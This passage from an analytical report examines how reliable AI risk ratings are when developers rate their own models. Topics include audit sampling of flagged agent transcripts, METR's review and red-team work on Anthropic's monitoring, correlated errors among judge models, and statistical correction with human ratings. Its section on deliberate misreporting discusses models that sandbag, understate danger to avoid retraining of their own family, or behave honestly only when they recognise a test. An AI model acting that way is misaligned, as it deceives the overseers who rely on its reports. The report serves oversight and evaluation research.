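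OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure that avoids the second conflict. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that the developer kept out of its training. A program calculates it, so it doesn't need a judge. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. OpenAI still chooses the text and reports the number, so the first conflict remains. Perplexity is also a poor measure of risk, because a model's danger comes from abilities such as breaking into computers, and the post acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which value.

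Both conflicts can remain when people do the rating. The 16 staff in Anthropic's survey rated their own employer's models, and Anthropic wrote the questions.

### Testing the defence

The best argument for self-rating is the volume of material to review. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review. If people reviewed the flagged transcripts instead, at five minutes each, the work would take about 210 full-time staff. But people could check the automated review with far less work. They could read a random sample of 400 flagged transcripts in about 33 hours, which would show to within five percentage points how often they agree with the automated review.

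Human review, another safeguard developers can point to, covers very little of this material at Anthropic. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week, or 1 in 2,000 of those flagged. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that it reads 50 to 100 million a week. Because reviewers see only what the automated stages pass on, they can correct false alarms but cannot find cases that the first stage missed. If 1 in 100,000 unflagged transcripts contained something serious, there would be 500 to 1,000 such cases a week, and a random sample of 400 transcripts would almost certainly include none of them.

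Planted cases work better for rare problems. Testers insert transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the system catches. If it catches all *n* planted cases, its true miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 cases. METR's *Featured Research* lists a related exercise from March 2026, in which METR tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents.

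A third defence is consistency over time. A rater with a constant bias can still show a trend correctly, as the February figure for the index suggests, but developers replace their models every few months, which can change the bias. MIT plans to re-rate its whole incident database when it changes models, and a developer could do the same with old work records.

The strongest argument for developers rating their own risks is that outsiders can't rate records they aren't allowed to see, and some of those records would help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that public evidence on automated R&D depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies have good reason to keep these records private, but that doesn't mean they must be the only ones to rate them.

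### Deliberate misreporting

A model can score a risk wrongly because of unintentional bias, or it can recognise the danger and deliberately understate it. Rewording the prompt or correcting for the average error can reduce bias, but a model that misreports deliberately could adapt to either change, so deliberate misreporting needs a different remedy.

The evidence that models can deliberately misreport comes mostly from artificial tests. Researchers have seen models deliberately perform badly when the prompt said that a high score would have consequences the model was trained or told to avoid. These tests give little indication of how often a grader would misreport in ordinary use. Using a list method borrowed from survey research, Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that models were hiding knowledge of their own misconduct, though they tested only four behaviours.

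Changing what the score will be used for can help distinguish a preference for familiar text from a deliberate lie, because only the lie should depend on the consequences. Suppose a model rates two transcripts with the same confirmed fault, one from its own family and one from an unrelated model. In one version of the prompt, the scores go into an archive, and in the other, the developer will retrain any model whose transcript gets a high score.

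| Pattern | Own family, archive | Own family, retraining | Unrelated model, archive | Unrelated model, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family bias only | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| General reluctance to cause retraining | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Protection of its own family | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The last pattern would be serious, but it wouldn't prove that the model had a plan, because training could have taught it to respond to such consequences without reasoning about them. Written reasoning that states the aim would be stronger evidence, but its absence would prove little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

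Another way to tell a blind spot from a lie is to ask the same model to find the fault in a setting where nothing depends on the answer. A model with a blind spot should miss it there too, while one that was lying might point it out. But the conversation format has to stay the same, because GPT-5 recognised faults in a fresh conversation that it overlooked in its own turn, and self-attribution bias explains that without any deceit.

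Both tests fail if the model recognises them as tests and behaves honestly until the stakes are real. Planting known cases among genuine ones makes the tests harder to recognise. But a model that lied only about the one case in a million that mattered most would still pass.

Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 addresses the broader danger of a model that secretly works against its developer. METR received an unredacted copy, so it could check for weaknesses that a public version might leave out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

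### What outside evaluators can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined the same subject as the R&D Automation Index, using internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

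METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The figures below show how much the answer depends on who rates what.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
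| Ratings of work records | Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | 26% |
| Informal staff polls | Staff productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Speed-up in benchmark progress | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models added | The same | 1.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with other developers' models included | The same | 1.4 times |

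The staff figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which notes that it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to use staff opinion as an easy substitute for model ratings.

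The index and METR's estimate measure different things, but a rough calculation shows how they fit together. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took people no time at all and everything else took as long as before, R&D would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI, which would be a factor of about 1.7. The difference suggests that much of the gain comes from work on which people and Claude collaborate, and METR also heard from staff that AI helps mainly as an assistant. The headline share of work that Claude "leads" could therefore stay flat while development continued to accelerate. (This calculation treats the index as a share of working time, which it may not be.)

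METR's work reduces the first conflict, since Anthropic didn't choose the conclusions, but some of the second remains. AP notes that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so some of the outside evidence may depend on model graders. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free tokens from the companies it evaluates. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to evaluate its models again has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

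Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

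Even so, the outside review disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she said the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

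In September 2026, Anthropic committed to going beyond occasional reviews by embedding evaluators from several independent organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the index. ANI reported at the time that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. McCandlish says METR's assessment is separate from Anthropic's commitment and began well before it.

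*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index with third-party validation. Embedded evaluators could start by validating Anthropic's index. They could draw a random sample of work records themselves, have two people rate each record without seeing Claude's rating, and publish Claude's signed error and the kappa for each pair of raters, including Claude. A competitor couldn't learn from these numbers how to build a better model.

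## Combining several models and correcting their scores

Developers and outside evaluators can average several models' risk scores instead of relying on one, but averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. To reduce shared errors as well, they can have experts rate a sample of the same threats and use the difference between the experts' ratings and the models' average to correct the models' scores.

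### When averaging helps

Suppose five models rate a threat that deserves a 3. If some rate it too high and others too low, averaging their ratings mostly cancels the errors. But if all five misread the same sentence and answer 2, the average is also 2.

Let σ² be the variance of each model's error from threat to threat, and *r* the average correlation between two models' errors. The error of the average of *n* models then has this variance:

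$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)}{n}$$

With fully independent raters, it would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth this many independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Five models whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. If each model typically misses by one point, their average misses by 0.82 points, compared with 0.45 for five independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.7 here.

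The formula doesn't detect a constant bias, such as every model rating every threat half a level too low, and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging can also hide a warning from a single model, as happened when a three-model jury pulled the scores of crisis replies towards the middle.

Shared errors also make statistical tests overconfident. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better answer in each pair and repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs. On one type of question, a test that counted all 1,000 votes in a set as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

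### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance.

Twenty models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to risk rating. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the overlap, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error for both models. If the models and the human all made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5.

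Later studies report correlations that fit the formula directly.

| Raters | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges (five small open-weight models, two prompts each) | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
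| The same three | Choosing between answers from a safety collection | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting 568 events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The second row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the last from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), and the others from Hossain and colleagues. The forecasting figure is probably the least comparable, because an unforeseeable event produces an error in every forecast. Human errors overlap too, but apparently less. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people doing the sentence task are worth about four to six independent people.

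Using judges from different developers reduces the correlation between them only slightly. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. But the correlation depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviations on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model, while most of the other models had correlations of around 0.90 with each other.

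More capable models seem to overlap more in their mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after an adjustment for chance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among the three frontier judges in the table, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight judges on the same pairs. But on the safety collection, three Gemini models overlapped only about as much as the small judges did.

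Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of this trend. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes real errors on 4% of the items. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, like the three frontier judges, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even though their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. Having people recheck the items that every frontier judge missed would be more informative.

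Even a correct value of *r* doesn't show how often every model fails at once, because two panels with the same average correlation can have very different rates of failing together. That rate may matter most for rare, serious threats. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

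A panel equivalent to more independent raters isn't necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added the five small judges to six frontier judges, which raised the effective number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges in the table. On two of Kohli's three sentence tasks, the best single judge clearly beat the panel of nine. But choosing the best judge requires trusted reference ratings, which can also be used to correct its scores.

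### Correcting an average with human ratings

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a method that combines many model ratings with a few human ones. The model rates all *N* items, experts rate a random sample of *n*, and the average difference on the sample corrects the model's overall average:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{model's mean over all } N + \text{mean of (expert} - \text{model) over the } n$$

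Suppose a model's mean severity over 1,000 incidents is 2.4, and experts rate a random 100 of them 0.5 higher than the model on average. The corrected mean is 2.9. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this correction gives, on average, the result the experts would have given, whatever the sizes of the two sets. It doesn't correct the experts' own errors.

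The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of expert ratings. The standard error is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{model}}^2}{N} + \frac{s_{\text{difference}}^2}{n}}$$

The two *s* terms are the standard deviations of the model's ratings and of the differences between expert and model. Suppose the experts agree with the model on 75 of the 100 incidents and rate the other 25 two levels higher. The average difference is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the corrected mean is 2.9 ± 0.18. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that extra model ratings reduce the uncertainty without adding bias, but they soon have little further effect. Having the model rate 10,000 incidents would narrow the interval only to ± 0.17, while 400 expert ratings would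 narrow it to ± 0.11.

The method can correct an average but not individual ratings, because it estimates how much severity the model missed in total without identifying which incidents it missed. In the same example, adding 0.5 to every rating would make the 75 correct ratings half a level too high and leave the other 25 one and a half levels too low. The average size of the error would rise from 0.5 levels to 0.75.

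A company that acts on every incident rated 4 or higher may care more about the share of such incidents than about the mean. The method can correct that share too, but less precisely when serious cases are rare. If the model rates 5% of all incidents at 4 or higher, and the experts agree on all 5 such incidents in the sample but find 4 more, the corrected share is 9%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends choosing how many human ratings to collect for each type of answer the model gives, which can narrow the interval. For instance, experts could rate a larger share of the incidents that the model rated 4 or 5, as long as the calculation accounts for the uneven sampling.

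The sample has to be random, at least within each such group. If experts rate only the cases that looked suspicious, the average difference between their ratings and the model's is weak evidence about the rest. The sample is also best drawn after the model has finished rating, so that the prompt cannot reveal which items people will check.

The correction is needed even when an AI judge agrees closely with people. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), the risk of a false finding from uncorrected scores peaked, for many agreement measures, when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error.

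The method also requires a minimum number of human ratings. Arawjo's software does not report a result with fewer than 15, so the 10 incidents in MIT's pilot would have been too few if each had only one rating.

A model whose ratings only loosely follow the experts' adds little to the human ratings, and newer versions of the method give it less weight. If the model has rated a very large number of items, the best weight reduces the number of expert ratings needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between model and experts. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when that square is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, 60 expert ratings are enough where 100 would otherwise be needed. There also seems to be a limit on the saving, since Kohli cites a proof that no correction can save more than half of the human ratings when the judge is no more capable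 than the model it evaluates. That limit would apply when a frontier model rates its own successor.

### What other remedies leave uncorrected

Most of the cheaper remedies deal with one kind of error each. The table puts the evidence for them side by side.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding judges from the rated family | In four open-weight families, judges favoured their own family by 6.7 points on average | Errors and preferences shared across families |
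| A fresh conversation for each rating | GPT-5's AUC on its own patches was 0.99, compared with 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one reply | Preference for the model's own style |
| Several runs | Five runs raised the reliability of p(doom) answers from 0.54 to 0.85 | Any error that recurs in every run |
| Written level definitions with examples | Thirty examples raised GPT-5's accuracy on the best clock drawings from 22% to 52% | Most errors on the worst drawings, where accuracy rose only from 35% to 41% |
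| Sending disagreements to people | 90% of a nine-judge panel's errors were on items where the judges disagreed | Errors on which all the judges agree |

When a model rates its own actions, the obvious first step is to have it do so in a fresh conversation, because this takes almost no extra effort and the measured effect is large. It doesn't help with rating bug reports or threatening messages, because the model didn't write them.

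Excluding judges from the rated model's family is sensible but not enough. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to questions with known solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, including models outside its family. This held even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that shared mistakes can raise marks without any favouritism. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this either.

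A panel can also include judges from several model families and still depend mostly on one model. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Three judges score each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (serious help with harming a child). The final score weights Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.70, GPT-5.4 at 0.25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.05, and a response fails at 1.7 or higher. If the judges give whole numbers, any score above 1 from Claude fails the response. When Claude gives a 1, the response fails only if GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or gives a 3 while Gemini gives a 5.

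All three judges were among the seven models tested. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 58.0%. Family bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could affect closer rankings. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements, and the panel's kappa with parents was 0.55, compared with 0.52 between two parents. These figures don't show whether the panel is more lenient towards Claude. The project collected 1,021 human labels for responses from five models, so it would be easy to calculate the panel's signed error for each developer.

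CAREBench also gives each judge a scale with written levels and four similar responses that people have already labelled, two acceptable and two unacceptable. The kappa of 0.55 is for the whole system, including the weights and the cutoff, so it can't be attributed to the examples alone. Examples also pass the labellers' judgement on to the judge, including their mistakes.

Repeated runs are more useful when something changes between them. For pairwise comparisons, Awuni and colleagues recommend asking in both orders and reporting how often the winner changes. A rate above 50%, like that of Gemma's judge, can't be due to random variation alone. But rewording doesn't remove errors that models share. When Kohli varied the wording, label order and temperature, the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9.

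Having people review the items on which models disagree catches many errors but can be a lot of work. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority vote was wrong on about 251 of these. If people judged all 681 correctly, they would remove most of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to read about two-thirds of the material. They would still miss the other 29 errors, which were on items where all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous items. About 9% of those were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors, enough to show that there is a problem.

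If the budget allows only one remedy beyond a fresh conversation, the random human-rated sample is the best choice because it can also show whether the other remedies are working. Decisions about individual threats also require human review of the most serious or disputed cases.

### What a published risk score should disclose

Few publications give enough information to judge a score. Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics. A published risk score should come with at least the following:

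- What the score measures (severity, likelihood or both), the period it covers, and the definition of each level.
- The exact model version, the full prompt and settings, and whether each rating took place in a fresh conversation.
- Any link between the rater and what it rates, such as a shared developer, and who chose the rater and whether they had already seen its scores.
- The number of items and of runs per item, how far the runs differed, and any rule for combining models, including weights and cutoffs.
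- For a panel, the correlation of the models' errors, the effective number of raters, and the result with each model left out.
- Who provided the reference ratings, how they chose the items, and how well two of them agree, calculated in the same way as the model's agreement with them.
- The signed error, the weighted kappa with its weights, and the counts for each level.
- The score before and after any correction, with the number of human ratings and a 95% interval.
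- Which cases people reviewed and how those cases were selected, and whether older items were rated again after a change of model or prompt.
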